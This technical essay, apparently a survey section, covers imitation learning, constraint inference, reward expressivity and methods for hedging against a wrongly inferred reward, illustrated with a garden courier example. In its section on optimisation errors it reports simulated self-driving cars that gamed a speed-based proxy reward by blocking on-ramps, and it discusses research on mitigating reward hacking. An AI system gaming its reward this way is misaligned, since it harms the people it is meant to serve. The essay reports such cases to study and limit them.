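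A demonstrator may want the route for its own sake. If a guide is showing visitors around a garden, a robot that leads them straight to the front door hasn't given the tour. Similarly, a robot that matches only a dancer's final pose hasn't performed the dance. State matching suits these cases if it preserves the order of the states. In other tasks, only a few steps and their order matter. For example, a courier may have to get a signature before handing over a parcel but can take any path to the house.

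### Inferring limits from avoided routes

*Constraint inference* is meant to learn limits from a demonstrated route without requiring the learner to copy the rest of it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. People rarely state such rules but follow them in every task, so a learner may be able to infer them from what people avoid.

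Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already knows the reward for the task, such as −1 for every step. They then look for the constraints that best explain why the demonstrator passed up better routes. They use the maximum-entropy model, so if $C$ is a set of forbidden states or actions, the probability of a run $\tau$ that obeys $C$ is

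$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the return, and $Z(C)$ sums the same exponential over every run that obeys $C$. Forbidding anything that a run could include but the demonstrator didn't do shrinks $Z(C)$ and makes the demonstration more probable, while forbidding something the demonstrator did would make the demonstration impossible. The best constraint therefore removes the most probability without ruling out a demonstrated run.

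Suppose a courier on foot has three routes to the door: 4 steps through the flowers, 10 steps around the bed, or 16 steps past a pond. The courier takes 10 steps. With no constraints, the probability of that choice is 0.0025. Forbidding the flowers raises it to 0.9975, and forbidding the pond as well raises it to 1. Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They add one constraint at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold, which they set to 0.1 in their main tests. Here, forbidding the flowers improves the fit by 6 and then forbidding the pond improves it by only 0.0025, so the algorithm forbids only the flowers.

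Without a restraint like this, the best explanation would always be that everything the demonstrator didn't do is forbidden, and the learner would be as restricted as it is under state matching. The restraint lets the legged robot step over the wall but still requires it to avoid the flowers.

The method can miss a constraint that didn't affect the demonstrator's route. The courier may dislike walking past the pond as much as walking through the flowers, but had no reason to go that way, so the recording contains almost no evidence about it. A robot with a delivery behind the house would therefore walk past the pond. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, the algorithm likewise missed a real ban on one diagonal move, because no agent heading for the goal would have wanted to make it.

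They also tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. To separate the walkers' aim from the limits on their route, they first learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm then found the obstacle, though not every square of it, and wrongly forbade three other squares. The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so a single recording of the courier cutting across a corner of the flower bed would stop it from learning a general ban on flowers.

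*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended this approach to continuous states and actions. Most later methods still assume a known reward because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior the reward doesn't. If the courier enjoys the view from the path, a learner that assumes a reward of −1 per step will attribute the detour to a ban on flowers.

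Demonstrations of several tasks can help. If the courier also walks to the shed and the greenhouse, those paths may cover most of the garden and leave only the bed untouched. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses such demonstrations without knowing any of the rewards. Its method accepts a new policy only if the policy's feature totals are a mixture of the demonstrators' totals. If every demonstration obeys a limit on the expected total of some feature, every mixture does too. In simulated grids, plain imitation did as well as this method on new tasks but became unsafe when the dynamics changed. The method is cautious, however, because if no courier entered the bed, it rejects any route that does, whatever the couriers' reasons were.

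### Prohibitions and penalties

Reward inference could treat the same limit as a large penalty instead of a ban. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail in new surroundings. In a version of the paper's example, an unsafe route is worth 2 and a safe route 1, and the demonstrator takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe route explains that choice. But if the surroundings change slightly, so that the unsafe route is worth 2.1 and the safe one 0.9, the unsafe route is still worth 1.0 after the penalty. The learner then takes the unsafe route, but a learner with a ban would still refuse it.

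Yue and colleagues tested inferred penalties and inferred bans in four gridworlds. They then raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made random moves twice as common. In the changed gridworlds, learners with an inferred penalty broke the constraints, while learners with an inferred ban obeyed them and earned about as much reward as the expert. The penalty was easier to learn, because the bound on the number of samples needed is larger for a ban by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, ignoring other constants. That factor is 100 if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

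The safety guarantee covers only hard constraints, and only where breaking the rule would have been advantageous in both the old and new surroundings. If the rule instead allows a certain total amount of harm, a learned cost can be outweighed much as a penalty can.

A ban can also be too rigid. Under reward B, crossing the flowers carries an extra penalty of 20, so the courier would cross them to save 30 steps but not to save 6. A robot that had learned a ban would take the detour even if it added 30 steps. The recorded detour fits both a ban and a penalty of 20, so the engineer has to decide which is more plausible. For stepping on a flower it is probably the penalty, though a ban would make sense for hitting a pedestrian.

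### Limits that come from the demonstrator's body

Constraint inference does not by itself distinguish what a demonstrator must not do from what they can't do. Scobee and Sastry describe a general model of cars that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car may stay below 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both as constraints. A robot with a better engine should keep the speed constraint and drop the acceleration constraint, but telling them apart again depends on knowing what the demonstrator could have done.

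Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a constraint learned from demonstrations also depends on what the demonstrator is physically able to do. Suppose a driver wants to avoid hitting a tree. At 10 m/s, with brakes that slow the car at 5 m/s², stopping takes 10 metres. If the car can't swerve, a careful driver will never be 8 metres from the tree and heading for it at that speed, because a crash would be inevitable. The driver avoids this state as reliably as the crash, so a learner that looks for avoided states will forbid both.

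Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, constraint inference recovers exactly the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. Control engineers call this set a *backward reachable tube*. The set is larger for a less agile demonstrator, so a more agile learner that uses it is more cautious than it needs to be. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² could stop in 5 metres, but it would keep the 10-metre margin inferred from a demonstrator with weaker brakes. Constraints transfer better from a very agile demonstrator to a clumsier learner, because the inferred set is then close to the real obstacle and the learner can work out its own margin.

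They tested this with simulated cars steering around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations each from an agile car and a sluggish one. The constraint inferred for each car resembled its backward reachable tube, which they had computed separately. They suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. They haven't tested this, and it would not help with the flower bed if every demonstrator had a cart.

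Another solution is to express the limit in terms that don't depend on the body. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a learner learned to keep a certain distance from a wall and transferred that rule to a new wall. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) learns constraints from visual demonstrations and has used them to plan safe movements on real robots, including with deformable objects. *CrossSafe* (2026) shares one concept of safety across five two-armed robots but works out which actions are safe for each body. Its tests concern collisions, where everyone agrees on what to avoid, whereas the courier's difficulty is knowing whether the flowers should be avoided.

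### Why rewards on single states lose order

A learner can check the limits discussed so far, on places and actions, one moment at a time. A rule about order is harder to represent. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They prove that no such reward can express some tasks, such as moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

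Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one of the states. In the garden, this could be a guide who has to lead visitors to the house by one path and back by the other, in either order. Let $l$ and $r$ be the total rewards for going out by the left and right paths, and $l'$ and $r'$ the totals for coming back by them. Both correct tours should have the best possible return, $M$, and both incorrect tours should have less:

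$$l + r' = r + l' = M, \qquad l + l' < M, \qquad r + r' < M$$

Adding the two equalities gives $l + r + l' + r' = 2M$, but adding the two inequalities makes the same sum less than $2M$. No choice of rewards can satisfy all four conditions, so better data wouldn't help the learner find one.

State occupancy has the same problem. Suppose the guide goes out by the left path and back by the right on Mondays, and does the reverse on Tuesdays. A robot could use the left path both ways on Mondays and the right path both ways on Tuesdays. It would get the tour wrong every day, yet its occupancy averaged over the two days would be identical to the guide's, even if the state records whether the group is going out or coming back.

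Abel and colleagues found that such tasks were common in random environments with four states and three actions, at least when they chose the acceptable policies at random. In a small environment, their algorithm can determine fairly quickly whether a given task has a suitable reward. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for transfer because a learner with different dynamics is effectively in another environment. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three other classes of task, including tasks with several objectives or an aversion to risk.

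The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state recorded which path the visitors took on the way out, a reward could favour the other path on the way back. But someone has to know which parts of the history the state needs to include.

### Learning rules about order

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses an algorithm to find what to remember. The algorithm describes constraints in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One rule in the paper's tests is to avoid blue regions until reaching a green one.

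The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it recombines and alters formulas to find one that every demonstration satisfies and that rules out as many of the learner's earlier runs as possible. Then it trains a policy to maximise the known task reward while satisfying that formula. It adds a small record of progress to the state, such as whether the learner has reached green yet, so that the policy can follow the formula.

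Cho and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks, wiping a surface, and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. One navigation task was to visit red, green and blue regions in that order. In new environments, the five comparison methods broke the rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one method that often got stuck at the start of the wiping task. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, but its rate still reached 63.3% on the peg task, partly because a run counted as a violation even if it broke the rules only briefly. Most of these violations were small. A real robot arm then inserted pegs into holes at three new angles, after four hours of training for each.

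The method can't distinguish a required order from a habitual one. If every courier closes the gate before picking up the parcel, a formula that requires this order will fit the data perfectly, even if the order is only a habit and the learner would be quicker doing the reverse. Recordings of couriers who do the two steps in different orders would rule that formula out.

### Matching steps in order

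Another approach is to follow the demonstrated sequence without matching its exact timing. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, treat the frames of one video as subgoals that the learner must reach in order. They show that ordinary ways of matching frames do not ensure this. Optimal transport, which includes the Wasserstein distance, can give the same score to a learner that visits the subgoals in reverse. Dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to fit another, preserves order but lets the learner wait at an early subgoal for most of the run.

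Their reward, ORCA, tracks how well the learner has covered the first $j$ frames in order by time $t$:

$$c_j(t) = \max\big(m_j(t)\,c_{j-1}(t),\; c_j(t-1)\big)$$

Here $c_j(t)$ is that coverage, and $m_j(t)$ measures how closely the learner's view at time $t$ matches frame $j$. The learner keeps its credit for earlier frames. Its reward at time $t$ is its coverage of all frames before the last, multiplied by how closely its view matches the last frame.

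Suppose a video has three frames, with the courier at the gate, then at the doorbell, then at the door. Let $m$ be 1 for a match and 0.1 otherwise. A robot that visits all three places in order gets a reward of 1 on reaching the door, while one that skips the bell gets 0.1. The second robot can still earn the full reward by going back to ring the bell and then returning to the door. With only these three frames, ORCA would preserve the order of the steps but let the robot take any route between them, even through the flowers. Adding a frame for every square would keep the robot on the path.

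Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten simulated manipulation tasks, using videos in which most of the movement was five to ten times as fast as normal. ORCA's return averaged 50% of the expert's, compared with 11% for the best frame-matching method and 16% for a simple rule that counted a subgoal as reached when the learner came within a set distance of it. On four humanoid tasks, ORCA's average return was 43.3, compared with 6.55 for frame matching.

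In one task the robot had to pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle. ORCA normally starts from a policy that spends equal time on each subgoal. Without that first stage, the robot took a shortcut, going straight to the bottle and leaving the stick behind. It still got partial credit for the stick subgoal because its arm started near the stick. ORCA also fails if the learner's body can't reach one of the subgoals, because the low match for that frame reduces all the later rewards. Someone then has to decide whether to drop the impossible step or give up the task.

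### What people keep from a demonstration

People also have to decide which parts of a demonstration to copy. In the 2002 head-touch experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 69% of infants copied the adult's head touch when her hands were free, compared with 21% when she was holding the blanket. If the infants were reasoning about her options, they treated an unnecessary movement as worth copying. But the blanket may have distracted them, as Beisert and colleagues concluded.

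In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation that doesn't require reasoning. Infants need their hands for support when they lean forward to touch a lamp with their heads, so they may find the adult's movement easier to relate to their own when the adult's hands are on the table too.

Older children often copy steps that are plainly useless, which psychologists call *overimitation*. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it in an opening at the front. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children copied both steps. When the box was transparent and they could see that the first step had no effect on the reward, the chimpanzees tended to skip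 that step, but the children still copied it.

Derek Lyons and colleagues argued in 2007 that children overimitate, or copy an adult's useless steps, because they automatically take the adult's deliberate actions to be causally necessary. The children in their experiments kept copying useless steps even after being trained to spot them and told to leave them out. Stefanie Keupp and colleagues proposed in 2013 that children instead see the route as part of the task, because they take it to be the proper way to do the activity. In their study, children criticised a puppet for leaving out useless steps, and did so more often when the puppet was acting in the same context as the original demonstration.

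Neither explanation establishes whether the children were right about what the demonstrator wanted. The experimenters followed a script and included the useless step to see who would copy it, so the demonstrator had no ordinary wish that the children could get right or wrong. Studies like these can show which cues observers respond to and that different observers learn different things from the same demonstration, but not how often a real courier would want the route kept.

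In a 2016 study, Mark Ho and colleagues had people move through a grid of coloured squares, some of which were safe to cross. People who were trying to show an observer which colours were safe took different routes from people who were only trying to reach the goal. A courier's detour may therefore be better evidence of a preference if the courier knows that a robot will learn from it than if a doorbell camera films it, because in the second case the courier has no reason to make the route informative.

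Robotics researchers rarely ask demonstrators which parts of a route they want a more capable learner to keep. For The Imitator Game, Zhou and colleagues asked people to watch a demonstration alongside two anonymous robots' attempts, rate how well each robot had imitated it, and choose the one they preferred. But the raters were observers, so their scores measure what looks like good imitation to someone other than the demonstrator. In Jonnavittula and Losey's study, students rated robots trained on their own demonstrations, but the researchers had set the tasks, and the robots were making up for the students' difficulties with a joystick.

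A more direct study would have people demonstrate a task of their own, show them the new routes open to the learner, and ask which ones they would accept. It would also need to ask again after they saw the results, since a courier might approve of crossing the bed beforehand but object once the robot had done it.

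## Which mistake costs more and how a learner can hedge

A robot that keeps to the courier's path may fail to take advantage of its legs, and one that acts on an inferred reward may walk through flowers that someone cares about. In the garden example, the first mistake reduces the robot's reward by 6 if reward A is true, and the second reduces it by 14 if reward B is true.

### The break-even point

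Let $p$ be the probability that B is true. Going around returns −10 in either case, while crossing returns on average

$$-4(1-p) - 24p = -4 - 20p$$

This is better than −10 only if $p$ is below 0.3, so the robot should stay on the path even when A is twice as likely as B. Because a recording of a courier with a cart doesn't change $p$, the decision depends on what the engineer believed beforehand. After seeing the same recording, an engineer who started at $p = 0.5$ would keep the robot on the path, and one who started at $p = 0.2$ would let it cross.

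If a shortcut saves $g$ and carries an extra penalty $L$ under B, crossing is better when $p < g/L$. With the garden's saving of 6, the threshold falls quickly as the possible harm grows:

| Extra penalty for crossing if B is true | Cross only if the chance of B is below |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | Always cross |
| 20 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 0.1 |
| 600 | 0.01 |
| 6,000 | 0.001 |

When the size of the penalty is also uncertain, the decision depends on its average. A 1% chance of a penalty of 1,000 adds 10 to that average, which alone outweighs the 6 steps saved.

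A large saving favors crossing. If the path took 30 steps instead of 10, crossing would save 26 steps, which is more than the whole penalty under B. The robot should then cross whatever $p$ is, and keeping to the path would be the worse mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the path is as safe for the robot as it was for the courier, which may be false, as with Cao and colleagues' robot arm by the bookshelf. A robot much heavier than the cart could follow the path exactly and still break a drain cover that the cart rolled over, and a state-matching objective would not penalize the damage.

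### Why optimisation makes errors worse

A learner that matches states has no reason to seek unfamiliar places, but one that maximises an estimated reward will go wherever the estimate is highest, including places where it is high by mistake. Suppose a robot can choose among untried routes that are all really worth −10, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. With 10 routes, it overrates the one that looks best by 4.6 on average, and with 1,000 routes by 9.7. A more capable learner has more routes to choose from, so it will overrate its chosen route by more, even if its estimates are just as accurate.

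*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true aim was to shorten everyone's commute, but the cars were rewarded during training for average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The trained cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true return fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

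The designers wrote this reward by hand, so the result doesn't show how often rewards inferred from demonstrations go wrong. But it shows that a reward can be accurate over all the usual behaviour and still produce a disaster once a learner optimises it. Plain reward inference doesn't limit how large that loss can be.

Several methods try to keep some of the benefit of an inferred reward while limiting the damage it can do. Their experiments change the terrain, controls or weather, but none gives the learner abilities that its demonstrator lacked.

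### Distrusting the reward where nobody tested it

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward that an engineer wrote. The engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has never thought about lava, so her reward doesn't account for it. The robot should treat her reward as evidence about what she wants, and only for the kinds of terrain she had in mind.

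If $\tilde w$ are the weights Alice wrote and $w$ are the weights she would really want, the method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi_{\tilde w}\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde w}$ is the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ are the feature totals of a run $\xi$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. A written reward is therefore likely if it leads to good results in training. Every weight on lava leads to the same results where there is no lava, so the robot stays as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start.

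The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. One approximation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treats the written reward as $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, then runs maximum-entropy inference on them. A cart that never enters the flower bed gives the robot as little information about flowers as Alice's training map gives about lava.

The robot then samples several sets of weights from its belief and chooses the run that does best under the worst of them:

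$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

In the garden, the worst case is −10 for going around and −24 for crossing, so the robot stays on the path. The probability of B affects this choice only by changing whether B appears among the robot's samples. If B has a probability of 1%, the break-even rule favours crossing. A robot that draws 50 samples has a 61% chance of drawing no B, in which case it crosses, but with 500 samples that chance is below 1%. The number of samples therefore implicitly sets how probable B must be before the robot is likely to stay on the path.

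Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the worst case depends on which behaviour is scored as zero. If the robot scores each route relative to crossing the flowers, crossing gets 0 under both rewards, while going around gets −6 under A and +14 under B. Going around has the lower worst case, so the cautious robot crosses. If the robot scores routes relative to the courier's path instead, going around gets 0 under both rewards, while crossing gets +6 under A and −14 under B, so the robot goes around. Someone therefore has to decide which behaviour counts as the safe default.

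The experiments compared three defaults. The first sets the value of the starting state to zero, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. The second measures each run against all the others available. The third measures each run against the average features of the training behaviour, so an unsure robot falls back on imitating what it did in training. The third worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also much more reliable than taking it over the whole run, because no single sample then has to contain the worst value for every kind of terrain at once.

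In the main experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. Robots that planned cautiously entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This was true even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. When the reward used the output of a terrain classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, every method did worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

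The method needs a prior that includes the true reward, although *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the designer need not have been able to write that reward down. If none of the robot's features distinguish flowers from grass, it cannot protect the flowers by being cautious.

A learner this cautious also gives up every shortcut through unfamiliar states, including those people would welcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as readily as lava. Similarly, a legged robot would never cross the bed, even for a courier who didn't mind.

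### Choosing among the compatible rewards

A learner can also count missed opportunities as losses. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect all the rewards compatible with the data into a set $\mathcal{R}$ and minimise the largest possible regret. For a learner planning under new dynamics, the choice is

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; \big(J^*(r) - J^{\pi}(r)\big)$$

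where $J^{\pi}(r)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $J^*(r)$ is the best return possible under it. Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation methods already have this form, including apprenticeship learning.

In the garden, the largest regret is 6 for going around and 14 for crossing, so a robot that must commit to one route goes around. If the robot can choose at random, it minimizes its largest average regret by crossing 30% of the time, which lowers that regret to 4.2 under either reward. However, it still tramples the flowers whenever it crosses, so a courier who cares about them would probably not consider this policy a compromise.

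The result also depends on which rewards the engineer allows. Suppose they include a reward C that gives a bonus of 20 for crossing the bed, perhaps because the courier wants someone to tread the soil down. C is also compatible with the cart recording. Going around could then miss out on 26, while crossing still risks only 14, so a robot that must choose a single route would cross to minimize its worst-case regret. Minimizing worst-case regret can therefore lead a robot into unknown places because they might hold a large reward, which maximizing worst-case return never does.

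Lazzati and Metelli list planning under new dynamics as one use of their framework, but their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves a simpler problem. It estimates how strongly a person prefers one given policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest values of this preference across all compatible rewards, then returns the midpoint as its estimate and half the range as the greatest possible error.

In one example, a simulated person called Alice likes some objects on a three-lane road more than others. After six pieces of feedback, her preference for always steering right over always steering left could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The range includes zero, so the feedback had not established which policy she preferred. Rob-ReL estimated 0.20, which could have been wrong by at most 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. A method that picked any one reward compatible with the feedback could have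 been wrong by as much as 1.64.

That warning may be more useful than the estimate. In the garden, the advantage of crossing could be anything from −14 to +6, and an engineer who saw this range would know to get more information before allowing the shortcut.

A less pessimistic option is to average over the compatible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the average reward. If A and B are equally likely, the average reward includes a penalty of 10 for crossing, so crossing has a return of −14 and the robot goes around. The break-even rule gives the same result.

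It is hard to decide how to weight the possible rewards without prior knowledge. Lazzati and Metelli prove that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally can make some policies more likely than others before any demonstration. They construct weightings that treat all policies equally and calculate the average reward exactly. For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, this average is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for any other action there. In unvisited states, their algorithm gives every action a score of one divided by the number of actions.

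Averaging all the possible explanations therefore gives a reward for repeating what the demonstrator did. If the robot in the garden has five actions, following the courier earns 1 per step and any action among the flowers earns 0.2. For demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes, the average reward is based on the logarithm of their action probabilities, much like the action-dependent reward that made AIRL fail when Fu and colleagues moved the wall.

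Lazzati and Metelli tested averaging over rewards without further knowledge on a 10-by-10 grid in which the learner's arrow actions moved it in the opposite direction from the demonstrator's. The learner tried to replay the demonstrator's actions in the same squares, although those actions now had opposite effects. Averaging this way therefore loses the main advantage of reward inference, which is that the learner can find different actions for the same purpose.

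### Charging for unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues let the learner pursue an imperfect reward but charge it for straying from a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving that people consider acceptable. If $\tilde R$ is the imperfect reward, the learner maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\Vert\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}-1\right]$$

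where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the occupancies of the learner and the base policy. If the courier's recorded states serve as the base, the weight $\lambda$ works like a dial between the two sides of the dispute. At zero, the learner simply follows the inferred reward, and at a very high value it does nothing but match states.

The method assumes that the imperfect reward and the true one are correlated over what the base policy does. If the correlation is $r$, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

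$$\frac{\Delta J(R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J(\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta J$ is the learner's gain over the base policy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under that policy. If the right side is positive, the learner has truly improved. A more closely correlated reward needs a smaller penalty, because the factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ falls from 0.44 at a correlation of 0.9 to 0.14 at 0.99.

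The penalty rises steeply for rare states. If 1% of the courier's recorded time came from trips straight across the flower bed, the square root of $\chi^2$ for a robot that always crosses would be 8.6. At 0.1%, it would be 27. The real courier never enters the bed, so the value is infinite, and in theory any positive $\lambda$ rules out the shortcut. In practice, a neural network estimates the divergence, so the penalty is finite.

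The table shows the true returns in four simulated tasks. Each figure is the median of five runs:

| Task | Base policy | Imperfect reward, no charge | Imperfect reward with charge | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

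The penalty prevented the collapse in every task, and the learners did better than the base policies they started from. In traffic and insulin dosing, the learner achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%. These figures use the value of $\lambda$ that performed best on the true reward in each task, and an engineer would not have the true reward to make that choice.

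Sometimes no value of $\lambda$ works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in small gridworlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploits a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. A useful $\lambda$ would rank the policy trained on the true reward highest. The penalty must be small enough for that policy to beat the safe one and large enough for it to beat the exploiting one. Such a $\lambda$ existed in all ten runs of one gridworld and in no runs of the other three, using one way of choosing actions and a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With another way of choosing actions, it existed in 40% and 50% of runs in two gridworlds and never in the other two.

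The same thing can happen in the garden. Suppose stepping over a low wall saves 2 steps and crossing the flowers saves 6, and both take the robot equally far from the courier's usual states. Any penalty for leaving those states that is small enough to allow the wall also allows the flowers, and the robot will prefer the flowers.

In all these tests, the learner and the base policy acted in the same environment with the same abilities. A learner with a different body would need Laidlaw and colleagues' extension of their theorem to occupancies over states alone, which applies when rewards don't depend on actions.

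### Stopping or handing over

A learner that is unsure can also stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that has two kinds of recording from the same expert. The first includes the expert's states and actions in a training environment. The second includes only states, like dashcam footage without the steering commands, and comes from a test environment with different dynamics.

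Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, keeps every policy that agrees with all the recorded actions. It picks one of these, $\pi_0$, to control the learner, and a small set $\Phi$ of others as *validators*. The learner stops at the first step $h$ where any validator would do something different:

$$\tau = \min\{h : \pi(s_h) \neq \pi_0(s_h)\ \text{for some}\ \pi\in\Phi\}$$

The real expert is one of the surviving policies, but the algorithm can't tell which. It needs validators that disagree with $\pi_0$ no later than the expert would, and a few are enough. Among $K+1$ policies drawn at random from the same pool, each has, by symmetry, at most a $1/(K+1)$ chance of disagreeing before all the others. With 19 validators, the expert would therefore disagree first at most 5% of the time. Goel and colleagues use this bound to prove that suitable small sets of validators exist whichever surviving policy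 is the expert.

If the policies are deterministic and there are $n$ recordings of each kind, both the rate of needless stops in training and the regret before stopping in the test environment shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This regret covers only the time before the learner stops, so a delivery robot that halts in the middle of a road does well by this measure. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and the learner is responsible for any bad position it leaves the expert in.

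They tested the handover in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game, by training the learner without wind and testing it with wind. Each of 20 trials used 30 recordings of each kind and three validators, chosen by a simpler procedure than the one in the proofs. With a suitable threshold, the learner almost never handed over in still air but often did in wind, which improved its landings.

Stopping would help the robot in the garden most when something blocks the path. A state matcher would cut through the outer row of flowers, the worst route under B. The policies that fit the courier's recordings would probably differ on what to do at the obstruction, so the robot would stop there instead. But it would never discover a welcome shortcut, because on an open path all of those policies would keep going, and the aim is only to match the expert. The guarantee also requires that the learner have the same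 actions as the expert, and that there be recordings of the expert under the new dynamics. A legged robot learning from a cart would need recordings of a courier with the robot's legs.

### Asking about the shortcut

The hedges so far mostly keep the robot on the path because it has no way to find out whether the courier minds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem, and the garden example shows the value of asking.

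If A and B are equally likely, a robot that doesn't ask does best by taking the path, which returns −10. With a truthful answer, it crosses when A is true and goes around when B is true, for an average of −7. The answer is therefore worth 3 steps on a single delivery and 300 over a hundred. Its value is highest at the break-even point, $p = 0.3$, where it reaches 4.2 steps per delivery. A robot could use this calculation to reserve its questions for shortcuts where the choice matters a lot and the right one is uncertain.

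People can give wrong answers, and this matters more as the possible harm grows. Suppose the courier's answer is wrong 10% of the time. If they approve the crossing, the chance of B falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the robot should cross. But if the penalty for crossing under B were 200 instead of 20, the threshold would be 0.03, and the robot should stay on the path despite having permission. To cross, it would need a second, independent confirmation, which would lower the chance of B to about 0.012.

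The learner can also ask for another demonstration, such as one by the same courier on foot. If it is impractical to wait for each recording before choosing the next, Villin and colleagues' method can plan all the requests in advance. This avoids relying on what the courier says in the abstract, but it takes more of their time and works only if someone can make the shortcut available to them.

If the courier won't know whether they mind footprints until they see them, the robot could cross once and wait for a complaint. Over ten deliveries, it would gain 60 if A is true and lose 14 if B is true, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance of B is below 0.81. This assumes the courier notices the damage and objects before the second delivery. If the robot lost 2,000 by crossing once under B, the trial would be worthwhile only if the chance of B were below 0.03.
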